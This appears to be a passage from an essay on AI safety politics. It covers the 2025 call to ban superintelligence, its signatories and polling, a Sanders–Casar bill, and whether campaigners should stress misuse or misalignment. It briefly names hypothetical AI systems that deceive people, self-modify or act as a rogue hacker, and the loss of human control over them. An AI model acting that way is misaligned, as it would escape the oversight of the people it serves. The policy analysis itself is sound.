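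Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton alongside Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names many more, including Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 letter on extinction, called this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later counted about 134,000 signatures.

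The signatories agreed on a demand more than on a threat model. Moore objected to machines "that nobody knows how to control", a clear reference to loss of control. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted systems that couldn't harm people through misalignment or malicious use. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that technology companies wanted AI to groom children and make fortunes from advertising. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, feared for the foundations of humanity.

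Acemoglu signed too, a year after he published *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong*. He could have signed without changing his mind, because a ban would also keep superintelligence away from Corporation X. But he signed nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, so his interest in control may have begun before the break-ins. Schneier's regret about the 2023 letter is a reason not to infer too much from any one signature.

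FLI published a poll alongside the statement. In the poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported unregulated development. This may overstate the opposition to a race, because some of those people may just want ordinary regulation.

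In March 2026, many groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which has a wider purpose. They included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the campaign group Pause AI and the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work. The declaration is about keeping people in charge of AI, but FLI's description of it also covers replaced workers, concentrated power, dignity and communities. So the people who had organised a coalition around superintelligence also found it useful to talk about jobs and families.

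Senator Bernie Sanders and Bannon both appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026 (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). They called for stronger oversight of AI, and Senator Elizabeth Warren supported a pause on advanced AI the next day (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*).

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published their bill a week later. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive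 people, and self-modify. The first ability is mainly about misuse and the other two are mainly about misalignment, so the bill addresses both.

The bill goes further than the 2025 statement, whose ban could end once scientists and the public were satisfied, so someone could sign the statement and oppose the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured approach. Trump had said that week he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

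Voters seemed more favourable. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the plan that month, and 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, according to Common Dreams. That is hard to compare with the June survey, in which only 21% preferred a ban to guardrails, because the proposals were different and the attack on Hugging Face came between the two polls. But the June survey found that 63% preferred a ban to no regulation, so a lot of the support for a ban may come from people who would be happy with milder regulation.

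The break-ins and public warnings from AI researchers also put pressure on Congress, so we can't credit the statement with everything that followed it. The statement hasn't yet produced a law, but it does show that a campaign can name loss of control as a threat and still win support beyond AI researchers and from more than one party.

### The case for each strategy

A campaigner who fears loss of control could reasonably lead with misuse. Fraud and biological weapons have known victims, established agencies already deal with them, and half the measures in the table would help against both misuse and loss of control. Talk of extinction can also drive away groups that would otherwise support regulation. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, from the digital rights group AlgorithmWatch, accuses the industry of using such talk to distract politicians from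 ordinary harms. It notes that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, adopted the language of existential risk in September 2023, praised the industry's voluntary rules in the same speech, and later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. That sequence doesn't prove causation, but a campaigner who wants AlgorithmWatch's help has to take its suspicion seriously.

A campaign about misuse may win only remedies for misuse. A legislator who has heard only about terrorists has no reason to pay for alignment research, and may think the work is finished once DNA companies screen their orders. Fear of foreign misuse can also speed up the race that alignment researchers want to slow. In the June survey, 71% prioritized keeping AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% preferred giving developers freedom to innovate. A government could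 pursue that advantage by building more powerful systems as fast as possible.

Allies may also feel used. A union that joined a campaign to protect jobs could leave once it had won money for retraining, and it might resent learning that the organisers had been worried about something else all along.

Naming misalignment avoids these problems, because allies know what they are being asked to support, and legislators hear why a test should look for deception as well as help with weapons. The break-ins have made the danger easier to explain. But misalignment still ranks low among most people's worries, and a campaign that demands a halt will lose some people who would accept mandatory testing. If the campaign fails to win a halt, it may not get mandatory testing either.

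Campaigners can also name both dangers. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, warned in a single sentence of a bioweapon, authoritarians who use AI to entrench their power, and a rogue AI hacker. Engagious recommends a similar message that starts with present harms such as lost jobs, moves on to Hugging Face, and only then describes future catastrophes caused by people or by AI itself. Naming both dangers seems best for measures that either would justify, provided the law's text also covers both, as California's 2025 act does. Campaigners for alignment research have less choice, because they can't explain what the research is for without mentioning misalignment.
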